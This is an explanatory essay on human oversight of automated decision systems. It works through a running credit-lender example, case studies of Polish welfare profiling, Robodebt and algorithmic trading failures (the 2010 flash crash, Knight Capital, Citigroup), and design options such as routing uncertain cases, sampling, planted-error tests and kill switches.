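|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 |
| 32 | 19 | 19 | 32 |
| 100 | 60 | 18 | 58 |
| 300 | 180 | 14 | 134 |

The last row has the same error rate as the mammography test. Researchers need many errors to measure anything with a few dozen participants, but a reviewer who is very useful at that high error rate can do harm when the machine is wrong only 1% of the time. To avoid adding errors overall at 1%, the reviewer in the example could reverse at most about 6 in every 1,000 correct decisions.

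The count gives every error equal weight, but errors are seldom equally serious. If all 1,000 decisions are refusals at the checkout lender, the 20 new errors are loans to people the lender considers too risky. If one in five of them defaults on a €400 loan, the lender loses up to €1,600, and six people get credit that it should never have refused them. Many people would accept that exchange. If the 1,000 decisions are approvals, though, the reviewer turns away 20 applicants the model had rightly accepted.

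Reviewers can introduce fewer errors of their own by deferring to the machine, but then they catch fewer of its errors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the same operator to check that the machine is doing it well. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task", as quoted in the European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025*.

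Suppose the machine is right in 99% of yes-or-no decisions, and a reviewer who judges each case independently is right in 90%. In 1,000 cases they will disagree 108 times, and the machine will be right in 99 of those cases and the reviewer in 9. A reviewer who knows these figures should nearly always defer to the machine, even when the file seems to support a different answer. That is sensible in any single case, but a reviewer who always defers no longer checks anything. Apparent automation bias may therefore be a reasonable response to a machine that is usually right.

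Bainbridge also observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with a somewhat arbitrary collection of the tasks they can't, which are often the hardest. At the lender, the model would handle the ordinary applications, and the analyst would get the contradictory files and suspected identity thefts. Without the easy cases, the analyst might not learn what a normal application looks like.

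### Reviewers who see the error but can't act

The failures described so far are failures of attention or judgement. A reviewer can also notice an error and let it through because they lack the authority to change the decision or would suffer for changing it.

Poland's job centres began to profile unemployed people in 2014. Software used 24 items of data, some from an interview, to put each person into one of three categories that determined what help they could get. About 30% were put in the category for people with the most serious difficulties, and in practice the centres offered them little. Clerks could overrule the software but did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early figures in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Most lacked the time to think a case through, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. The EDPS adds that some local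 managers discouraged or banned overrides.

Clerks overrode fewer than 1% of the software's decisions, although they did not think it was nearly always right. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to correct it openly, and that some worked around it instead. They could do this during the interview because they had to match an open answer about obstacles to work with one of 22 options. An auditor who counted only the recorded overrides would have missed these corrections.

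*How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, argues that research has focused on people's cognitive limits and neglected the policies, organisations, professional roles and technology around them. Australia's Robodebt scheme supports that argument. From 2016 to 2019, software compared tax records with the incomes welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to a demand for repayment. Staff were formally responsible for checking these demands. According to the EDPS, they had the power and knowledge to stop wrong ones, but many passed them on without proper review because internal targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

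These failures need different remedies. Better screens might have helped the radiologists, but not a Polish clerk whose manager had banned overrides. More authority would have helped that clerk, but Robodebt's staff already had authority and needed different targets. Similarly, one of Darapaneni and colleagues' conditions for real oversight is that reviewers with throughput targets can override the machine without harming their careers.

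The checkout lender can find out which problem it has by comparing its reviewers' private judgments with their decisions. Suppose it includes 100 old refusals that it knows to be wrong in their normal work, and they approve 30. If they recognise the same number as wrong when asked in confidence, they are missing the other errors. If they recognise 80, something is stopping them from approving applications they believe were wrongly refused.

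### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world that call for human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Green argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make bad systems look acceptable.

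The second flaw, which follows from the first, is that a rule allowing a person to override an algorithm makes an agency feel safe using it, even though the rule doesn't resolve officials' worries that the algorithm is inaccurate or too rigid. In experiments, people tend to override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse, and they give extra weight to whatever factors the algorithm emphasises. Green argues that if officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

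One of Green's examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. The court upheld the sentence in that case because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls the reasoning circular, because scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences and otherwise serve no purpose.

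Oversight can also shift blame to people with little power. Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false match by facial recognition software. The companies behind the software and the city's police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators did make mistakes, but Green places more responsibility on the leaders who bought the system and the companies that sold it.

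Green would not simply remove the reviewers. The proposal is that an agency must justify both the algorithm and its oversight before using either, in two stages:

1. The agency writes a report on whether an algorithm suits the decision at all. The case is weaker if the decision needs individual discretion or if the algorithm has not passed rigorous tests. If people are to oversee it, the agency must show by experiment that they can, first with laypeople and then with the staff who will do the work. It must also plan how to monitor them after launch.
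2. The public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency may not use the algorithm until they approve it.

The rule would have exposed the weakness of Poland's arrangement if a trial had reproduced the clerks' workload and their fear of supervisors, which a laboratory trial might not have done. Trials also need realistic error rates, because a reviewer who improves decisions when the machine is wrong 30% of the time may make them worse when it is wrong 1% of the time. At a 1% error rate, the lender needs about 10,000 reviewed cases to include 100 errors, and its estimate of the share that reviewers catch would still have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. One analyst reviewing 300 cases a day would take about 33 days, which is affordable for a lender but perhaps not for a small town.

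A trial before launch isn't enough, because reviewers' behaviour can drift just as a model's performance can. Darapaneni and colleagues cite a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back to their earlier habits. The continued monitoring Green demands would cover this kind of drift.

Green wrote about governments, but a private lender has no voters to approve its report. Its board could demand the same evidence, but the board profits from the system, so a regulator would be a more independent judge.

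### What review is for, if not accuracy

The best reply to Green is that reducing the average number of errors is only one purpose of review. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, identify two others. Review makes a person answerable for a decision, since the law can't hold software liable. It also lets someone respond to circumstances that fixed rules don't cover. In their example, a teacher who asks why a student's marks keep falling may learn of an undiagnosed learning disability or of siblings who need care at home, and can then offer more time or a different kind of test.

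Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, shares much of Green's scepticism but helps explain the appeal of human involvement. Clyde argues that if a firm had enough people to review every decision properly, they could make the decisions themselves. People want a human decision-maker who can discuss the decision and justify it to them. Average accuracy statistics don't measure this ability. The camera buyer got both a correction and an answer from someone who could understand the complaint.

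Green agrees that individual justice needs human judgement when a decision involves ethics or context, and concludes that people should make such decisions with little or no help from an algorithm. The disagreement is over whether a person can still provide that judgement after a machine has proposed an answer. The hotline staff did, by drawing on facts that were not in the score. The participants in the hiring and lending experiment had no such facts, because they were given the same information about each applicant as the model.

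The argument about dignity also doesn't justify every kind of review. Poland had a clerk in every case, yet the unemployed had no right to learn how the system reached its result, to challenge it or to demand that a person intervene. Robodebt's recipients gained nothing from an employee who approved the demand without reading it. Darapaneni and colleagues hold that responsibility for a system's behaviour should trace back to someone who understood it and could influence it. A clerk with no time and a hostile manager could do neither, and naming that clerk as the responsible person makes them the scapegoat Green describes.

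Reviewers can use their discretion unfairly as well as kindly. Green cites several studies in which judges overrode risk scores in harsher and racially biased ways. In the hiring and lending experiment, German and Italian participants preferred applicants of their own nationality. A lender that lets its analysts make exceptions therefore has to check who receives them, with the same methods it uses to check the model for bias.

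Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is well supported for quick, routine approval of a model's output, but too sweeping for experts who have time and extra information. The evidence that oversight legitimises bad systems consists of telling cases, and nobody has measured how often it happens. Poland is a partial counterexample, because the clerks' presence didn't stop campaigners, auditors and the human rights commissioner from attacking the system. The Constitutional Court ruled against it in 2018, finding that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data it used. The government then decided to abolish it by December 2019, but by then it had sorted people for about five years.

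Appeals are the easiest kind of review for both sides to defend, because people who contest a decision often have information that the model lacks. Suppose 1% of the checkout lender's 25,000 daily refusals, or 250, are wrong. If analysts with the same skill as the reviewer in the earlier example checked every refusal, they would fix 150 errors but wrongly reverse 495 refusals. At five minutes per refusal, this would take about 300 analysts. Now suppose they check only the 500 refusals that applicants contest, which include half of the wrong ones. Because 25% of these refusals are wrong, six analysts can fix 75 errors while wrongly reversing about eight refusals.

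That leaves 175 wrong refusals a day. The analysts saw and upheld 50 of them. The other 125 applicants never complained, perhaps because they had paid another way or assumed the computer was right.

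## How can people oversee decisions they cannot review one by one?

The lender in the last example still makes 125 wrong refusals each day that nobody contests. Having analysts read every refusal would create more errors than it fixed. So the lender has to choose which cases people review, and make sure the reviewers can change something when they find a fault.

### What makes oversight meaningful

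*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and derives from this four conditions that the person in charge must meet.

| Condition | Meaning | How the lender's duty officer might fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can change the system or its effects | The pause button only sends a request, which engineers read on Monday |
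| Epistemic access | Knows enough to recognise the risk and choose a remedy | The screen shows the overall refusal rate but no rates by group |
| Self-control | Can choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | The night shift is eight hours of watching a flat line |
| Fitting intentions | Wants to reduce the risk | A bonus depends on how many loans go out |

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens, and that an effective overseer must also have fitting intentions. So a firm can't make someone responsible just by putting their name on a form. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls such as a stop button that doesn't work. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who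 had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

Intentions are the hardest of the four to design for. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, though satisfying work could make good intentions more likely. The Robodebt staff had the power and knowledge to stop wrong demands, so on this account the problem was their intentions, which their work targets had shaped.

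An older account, from the debate on autonomous weapons, applies to the whole system and not only to the overseer. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under "tracing", every outcome must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) points out that the two conditions need to hold only for some of the many people involved. This suits fast systems, because a credit committee that understands the model can satisfy the tracing condition for decisions its members never see.

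Tracking requires more than following instructions. When the lender refused the camera buyer at 12.0%, the software applied the committee's 10% threshold exactly. But the committee wanted to refuse people who were unlikely to repay, and the score came from an unpaid bill belonging to someone else with the same name. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes "proximal" tracking of the immediate instruction from "distal" tracking of the purpose behind it, which can fail even when the instruction is followed perfectly.

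The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published guidance on 23 July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final version calls for reviewers who consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, have manageable workloads and have real authority to override its decisions. The consultation draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), gives examples of what such a reviewer adds. An algorithm may flag a huge amount as fraud where a person would see a misplaced comma, or rate a warehouse worker as a poor performer for arriving late on the day of a dentist's appointment.

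The guidance explains when a decision stops being "solely" automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. Under most of the designs below, decisions that no person reviews remain solely automated. A lender that sends 2% of its applications to reviewers still decides the other 98% by machine alone, so Article 22 still applies to them.

### Passing uncertain cases to people

In routing, the model decides the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to people. If it sends them 2% of the lender's applications, reviewers get 4,000 a day. At five minutes each, that is 333 hours of work, which takes 48 reviewers instead of the 2,400 needed to review every application.

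Routing helps if errors are concentrated in the cases it selects. Suppose 1% of the lender's decisions, or 2,000 a day, are wrong, and 600 of these are among the 4,000 routed cases. Reviewers who correct 60% of wrong decisions and wrongly change 2% of correct ones, as in the earlier example, fix 360 errors and create 68. If the lender had picked its 4,000 cases at random, only about 40 would be wrong, and the same reviewers would fix 24 errors and create 79.

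Reviewers never see the other 1,400 errors, because those scores are too far from the threshold to be sent for review. If the lender sends reviewers scores between 9% and 11%, the camera buyer, at 12.0%, still gets an instant refusal. Mistakes near the threshold also cost the lender least, since applicants at 9.9% and 10.1% carry almost the same risk. A reviewer is more useful when new information could change the score substantially, for example when the credit file and the application show different dates of birth. The lender can send such cases for review whatever their score.

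Someone has to build the rule that hands unusual cases to a person. The EDPS warned in its 2025 briefing against assuming that systems do this by themselves. A system may detect that it is very uncertain and still proceed if it has no mechanism for deferring to a person. The EDPS suggests, for example, that software for welfare claims should alert an operator when income records conflict with the income a claimant has declared.

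Sterz and colleagues describe a more formal kind of routing based on conformal prediction. The software proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set holds a single answer, the software acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, limiting people to the set made the joint decisions more accurate. The lender could use this method to sort job descriptions into occupations. "Nurse at a children's hospital" would produce one answer, while "runs a food stall" might produce both "self-employed" and "casual work" and go to a reviewer.

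Even with a 99% guarantee, the correct occupation can be missing from as many as 2,000 of the 200,000 sets a day. If such a set holds one answer, nobody reviews it, and if it holds two, the reviewer has to choose between two wrong answers. The guarantee also assumes that new descriptions resemble the ones used to set it up, so it can fail if the descriptions drift.

Drift also affects the reviewers' workload. The 48 reviewers can handle 4,032 cases a day. If a change in applicants makes 10% more cases uncertain, the queue grows by about 370 cases a day, which creates a temptation to review faster or quietly narrow the range of scores that count as uncertain. The lender should decide in advance who may do either, and treat a growing queue as a warning of drift.

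### Checking a random sample

A random sample can include the confident errors because every decision is equally likely to be selected. If a share p of decisions is wrong, the chance that n random decisions include no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n. If reviewers find no errors in 3,000 randomly selected decisions, the lender can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. At the lender's volume, that still allows up to 200 wrong decisions a day.

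This assumes that reviewers notice every error in the sample. If they notice only 60% and find none in a sample of 3,000, the error rate could still be 0.17%, or about 330 wrong decisions a day. Reviewers are also limited to errors that checking can reveal. They can see that a bill belongs to another person, but not whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

The number of decisions sampled matters far more than the share of the total they represent. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, recommends a defined sampling rate and gives 10% as an example. At the checkout lender, 10% would require 20,000 reviews a day and 238 reviewers, and would give more precision than necessary. A town hall that makes 50 decisions a month would review only five. If all five were correct, then at the same level of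 confidence, as many as 21 of the 50 could still be wrong. Small organisations therefore have to check most of their decisions or combine samples from many months.

The EDPS also wants samples to contain different outcomes, which is good advice for the lender. A random sample of 3,000 decisions includes only about 375 refusals. Even if all of those are sound, up to 0.8% of all refusals could be wrong, which is again 200 a day. If the lender drew a separate sample of 3,000 refusals and all were sound, that limit would fall to 25 a day.

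Reviewing a sample of decisions directly helps only the people in the sample, but an error found there can reveal the same error in many other cases. For example, if an analyst finds that someone was refused because of a bill belonging to another person with the same name, software can search the log for every refusal in which the date of birth on the bill differs from that of the person refused. This method won't find errors outside the sample that have a different cause from those found in it.

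### Delaying or undoing harmful decisions

A lender that gives an instant answer at the checkout can still hold the decisions that follow, letting them take effect at once only if any harm would be small or easy to undo.

| Decision | Harm if it is wrong | Possible design |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a €400 loan | Debt the borrower can't repay | Immediate, with free cancellation for two weeks |
| Refuse a loan | The shopper loses the purchase or pays another way | Immediate, with the shop's offer held open for a day in case of a complaint |
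| Report a default to the credit bureau | Other lenders refuse the person too | A seven-day wait and a check of the daily total |
| Put someone on a fraud list that lenders share | Loss of access to credit, perhaps for years | No effect until a person has examined the case |

People can sometimes oversee held decisions without reading each one. If 4% of the lender's 175,000 daily loans default, it sends the bureau 7,000 reports a day, and reading them all would take 83 people. But one person can see that the total has jumped to 12,000, hold the whole batch and discover that the payment app was down. If the reports went out immediately, the lender would have to withdraw thousands of false ones, and withdrawing them wouldn't undo a rejection that a landlord or bank had already made.

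The Dutch authority applies the same idea to public bodies that use software to select people for investigation. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that they may do this without a specific law if any consequences for the person begin only after meaningful human intervention. For example, software may select a tax return for an inspector to read, but the selection itself must not significantly affect the taxpayer. In August 2025, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens urgently asked the Dutch tax authority for a plan to test its selection tools against Article 22 (*Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025).

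A hold on a suspicious payment needs a rule for what happens if nobody reviews it in time. If the payment goes through after an hour unless someone objects, a fraud ring can get payments through by submitting more than the reviewers can check. If it stays blocked, an honest customer may miss the rent because the fraud team was short-staffed. The lender could release small amounts and keep blocking large ones, but someone with authority should make that choice before the queue builds up.

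### Who appeals, and who doesn't

Appeals bring reviewers a high share of wrong decisions, as the earlier example showed, but they miss whole categories of error. People don't appeal against a loan they were glad to get but can't afford. A woman refused at 11% can't see that the lender approved a man with the same finances. Many people with a good case give up or never learn that there was anything to contest.

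Appeals can mislead a lender about which groups its errors affect most. Suppose it wrongly refuses 125 people a day in each of two groups, and 100 people in the first group appeal but only 25 in the second. Judged by appeals, the model would seem to make four times as many errors in the first group. If the lender retrained the model on successful appeals, the second group would benefit less. The lender could find out which group's wrongly refused applicants are less likely to appeal by reviewing a random sample of refusals from each group and comparing the results with the appeals.

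What the lender tells people affects how many challenge its decisions. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the Dutch authority's draft guidelines treat an explanation as how people check their data and use their right to challenge a decision. The camera buyer was told only "missed payment", when "missed payment to a phone company in May 2025" would have helped trace the error to the namesake. But Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance on right to explanation* reports that the authority also considers it currently impossible to adequately explain opaque models, such as large neural networks. Firms that use such models are unlikely to meet their GDPR duty to explain, and their customers will struggle to find grounds for an appeal.

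### Testing the overseers

All these designs rely on reviewers noticing errors, so the lender has to measure how often they do. The most direct way is to plant errors in their normal work. The Dutch draft compares this to mystery shopping, with the organisation adding misleading data or wrong outputs and checking whether reviewers object. The EDPS checklist includes similar tests, provided they don't impair the operators' work or affect real people, so the lender's software would have to intercept the test answers before they took effect.

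If 1% of the 4,000 cases the lender routes each day contain planted errors, the team sees 100 of them in two and a half days. If it catches 60, its estimated detection rate is 60%, give or take ten percentage points. A single reviewer sees fewer than one a day and would need about 120 working days to get an equally precise estimate, so the method is better for judging the system than for ranking staff. It also tests only for errors that somebody has thought of.

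Another test has reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's answer, which the Dutch draft calls cognitive forcing. Suppose reviewers judge 80 of 100 planted cases correctly on their own, but only 55 after seeing the machine's wrong answer. They lacked the skill or information to solve 20 of the cases, and changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 25. Training might help with the 20, while the 25 are a reason to keep hiding the machine's answer until reviewers have recorded their own. The EDPS also recommends periodically testing operators without the system, which would show whether they are losing skills they no longer practise.

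Review time is easy to record but can be misleading. Someone who clears a five-page file in four seconds can't have read it, but someone who takes five minutes may not have been reading either. If the lender imposes a minimum time, some reviewers will wait before they click. The Dutch draft sets no ideal time because the right amount depends on the context. Comparing the time each reviewer spends on easy and difficult cases is more informative than an average, since a person who is thinking should slow down for the difficult ones.

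Override rates are the most popular measure and the easiest to misuse, because they don't show whether the overrides were right. Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 decisions, of which 30 are wrong, and each overrides 20, a rate of 2%. If 18 of the first reviewer's overrides are right but only two of the second's are, the first reduces the number of wrong decisions from 30 to 14, while the second increases it to 46.

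A low override rate may mean that the machine is accurate, that reviewers approve everything, or that they fear their managers, as the Polish clerks did. The Dutch draft recommends the figure only as a starting point for further investigation, and warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to challenge an algorithm openly. Planting errors helps to separate these explanations, because a team that catches most of the planted errors but overrides few real decisions probably has an accurate machine. A persistently high rate of justified overrides means that people often need to intervene, which the EDPS regards as a sign of deficient design. It thinks such a system should not go into production until the risks have been dealt with.

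### Connecting three layers of oversight

When software matches a shopper to the file of someone with the same name, a reviewer who corrects the resulting bill helps only that shopper. Someone else has to change the software. For this reason, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers.

| Layer | At the lender | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
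| Real-time | Duty officer and analysts, who handle live warnings and held cases | A single decision, or whether the system keeps running |
| Systemic | Developers and credit committee, who study drift, samples and appeals | The model, the threshold, the matching rules or the staffing |
| Compliance | Compliance officer, who checks the others against laws and contracts | Can require a retraining, or demand logs from a vendor |

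Each layer of oversight works only if the relevant information is available, someone notices it and interprets it correctly, that person is able to intervene, and a feasible intervention exists. The namesake error could have gone uncorrected at any of these points. The date of birth might be in the bureau's file but missing from the analyst's screen. The analyst might overlook it, or mistake the difference in dates for a typing error. They might be allowed to correct the shopper's file but not the matching rule. A stricter rule might leave thousands of honest applicants with no matching credit file.

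The EDPS briefing concentrates on real-time oversight because an operator can then step in before a decision takes effect. At the checkout, an operator would have less than a second to do so, so the briefing's argument applies only to the cases the lender routes or delays. Oversight of the remaining cases comes mainly from the systemic layer, where corrections protect later applicants.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Filling in the template exposed such gaps, but the researchers did not measure whether oversight caught more errors afterwards.

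### Software that checks software

A program can check all 200,000 decisions before they go out, which no team of reviewers can do. The program may be a simple rule, a second model trained separately, or a language model that reads the whole case, much as Claude read Anthropic's flagged transcripts. A simple rule could, for example, stop any refusal based on a file with the wrong date of birth.

How many errors a checking model catches depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. If it catches 90% of errors when its mistakes are unrelated to the system's, it would miss 200 of the 2,000 wrong decisions a day in the earlier example. But if half of those errors come from faulty credit files that the checker also reads, it would miss all 1,000 of those and a tenth of the rest, for a total of 1,100. When the two models agree on such a case, their agreement may look like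 strong confirmation even though both relied on the same faulty file.

A checking model from a different vendor can still miss errors in the bureau's file if both models rely on that file. The checker needs a separate source, such as a confirmation from the phone company. Even then, it produces false alarms. If it stops 2% of 198,000 correct decisions, people have to review those 3,960 decisions along with the errors it caught.

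Someone also has to test the checker. Gaube and colleagues' template has an entry for how oversight tools can fail, for example because their data arrive late, and they note that attackers may target the oversight itself. A fraud ring that learns which rule triggers a check can stay just below its threshold. The lender can test the checker with planted errors, as it does its staff, preferably using errors that the checker's developers haven't seen. A second checker could monitor the first, but it would need testing too. At some point, people have to compare a random sample of cases with evidence that neither program used, for example by calling the phone company.

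### Accountability for the whole, or a person for each case?

Officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, have questioned how much a person in the loop contributes. They suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more (Alexander, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, May 2026).

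The case for that view is strong when decisions are fast and numerous. An executive responsible for the lender's error rate can change the threshold, hire analysts or withdraw the model, while a reviewer with 84 seconds per file can do none of these. Several respondents to the Dutch consultation raised the same concerns as Green about scapegoats and false legitimacy, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*.

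The opposing view focuses on the person the decision affects. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) argues that organisations should not leave credit approval, healthcare, employment or criminal justice entirely to automated systems, and that people should keep the final say or a power of review. Holding an executive accountable does little for someone who has lost a job or a home through a mistake that a five-minute review would have caught. Accountability also tends to come late, and the executive may have left by the time a court rules. A small error rate can look excellent in an annual report even when the errors harm 200 people every day.

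Requiring a person to review every checkout loan is too strict, because it would end instant credit and might not even reduce errors. But making an executive accountable for the loan decisions as a whole is worthwhile only if someone measures how accurate they are overall. The executive needs an error rate from random samples, a detection rate from planted errors and a published limit for each, and must face a personal penalty if the lender breaches either limit.

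Decisions should still wait for a person to review them if they would cause serious harm, are hard to undo and can be delayed. Adding someone to a shared fraud register and dismissing an employee both meet these tests. Waiting only helps if the reviewer can obtain relevant information the system didn't have.

That leaves decisions that are dangerous but can't wait for review. A trading firm's order may execute within a fraction of a second, and the firm usually can't take it back once another party has accepted it. Review, sampling and appeals all come too late to stop that order, so people have to limit beforehand what the system can do.

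## What stops a fast system that has gone wrong?

The number of people exposed to a faulty system depends on how fast it makes decisions and how long it keeps running:

people exposed = decisions per minute × (minutes to detect the fault + minutes to halt the system)

The checkout lender decides about 139 applications a minute. If an alarm takes 30 minutes to go off and staff need another 10 to stop the model, about 5,600 people apply in the meantime. To estimate the total harm, the lender multiplies that figure by the share of decisions that are wrong and the average harm of a wrong decision.

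About 2,100 people would be exposed if the lender cut the detection time from 30 minutes to 5, compared with 4,300 if it cut the halting time from 10 minutes to 1. If the lender discovers the fault from unpaid loans after 90 days, 18 million people will already have applied, and halting the system faster will make almost no difference.

Trading firms have the longest experience with automated decisions made too fast for people to check, and regulators have investigated several of their failures in detail.

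### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), by staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), examines the causes.

A large investor's program was selling 75,000 futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. It matched its pace to recent trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster as volume rose. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. it sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion. By then, buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of that morning's level, and the sale of 1,100 contracts drove the price down 12.75 points in about half a second.

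At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds, a decision no person could have made in half a second. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover.

The pause in futures trading did not cover shares. According to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some falling shares, but orders moved to other venues that had fewer buyers and may not have coordinated with it. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures had stopped falling. CME Group believes its pause helped the recovery. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the timing supports it.

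The five-second pause worked, but the slowdown at a single stock exchange did not. The selling program had no price limit, and no rule paused all the share markets together for a fall of this kind. On 9 March 2020, US exchanges stopped all share trading together for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 fell 7%.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces its failure to software the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

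| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using a function called Power Peg but leaves the code on its servers |
| 2005 | Knight moves the counter that tells Power Peg when an order is complete, and does not retest the function |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installs new code on seven of eight servers. It reuses the signal that once activated Power Peg |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system starts sending staff emails that report the error "Power Peg disabled" |
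| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and the eighth server sends orders without stopping |
| Over the next 45 minutes | Staff remove the new code from the seven correct servers, which activates Power Peg on those as well |

Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. It lost over $460 million, roughly $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

The firm's system sent 97 emails before the market opened, giving 89 minutes' warning, but nobody had designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up on a monitoring screen. The screen lagged behind events, raised no alerts and did not show the limits that the position had exceeded.

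Knight didn't compare the orders leaving its router with those entering it, and had no procedure for shutting the router down. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed that limit in about a second. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of $6.65 billion.

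Very little worked at Knight, whose checks for erroneous orders came before the router, where the fault occurred. One of its trading groups had software that shut down certain strategies when losses became too high, so the firm knew how to build such a control. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the SEC's market access rule (SEC, 2013).

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On a bank holiday morning in London, a Citigroup trader wanted to sell European shares worth $58 million. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of their value, which created a basket of orders worth $444 billion.

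A price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price of the index. The field the trader checked therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode them. One warning should have shown the value of the whole basket, but instead showed that the value was unavailable because data were missing. A final pop-up did show the total, by then $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

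The list also contained 65 "hard" blocks, which a trader could not override, according to the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's separate *Final Notice* (2024). These and later automatic controls stopped most of the basket.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Left after the hard blocks | 291 | $196 billion |
| Left after closed markets and missing data stopped seven more | 284 | $189 billion |
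| Suspended automatically during selling | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still available for sale when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The trading program was designed to spread its sales over the whole day to get a good price, which also left time to cancel. Selling began at 8:56:40. The trader noticed something wrong at 9:07, but the basket was not cancelled until 9:10:30, after several attempts. At the average pace, Citigroup would have sold about $350 million of shares in those last three and a half minutes.

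A European share index fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

The most important missing control was a hard limit on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. By the time of the incident that limit was $4 billion, which would have stopped the entire order.

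Human monitoring failed. The team that normally watched these trades was on leave. The team covering for it received 284 alerts about large orders but did not escalate them. It phoned other desks and checked the news to find out why the market was falling. A third team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team emailed about the problem at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

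### The controls, in order

A firm can place controls at several points between a decision and its effects.

| Control | In trading | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on each action | Blocks an order with an extreme price or size | Sends any loan above €2,000 to an analyst |
| Cap on the total | Stops orders when their combined number or value gets too high | Stops lending if more than €1 million goes out in ten minutes |
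| Circuit breaker | Pauses a market for everyone | A checkout platform pauses every lender that relies on a faulty credit bureau |
| Kill switch | Halts the system and cancels its open orders | The duty officer stops the model |
| Safe fallback | Staff sell off unwanted positions gradually | A simple scorecard approves only small loans |

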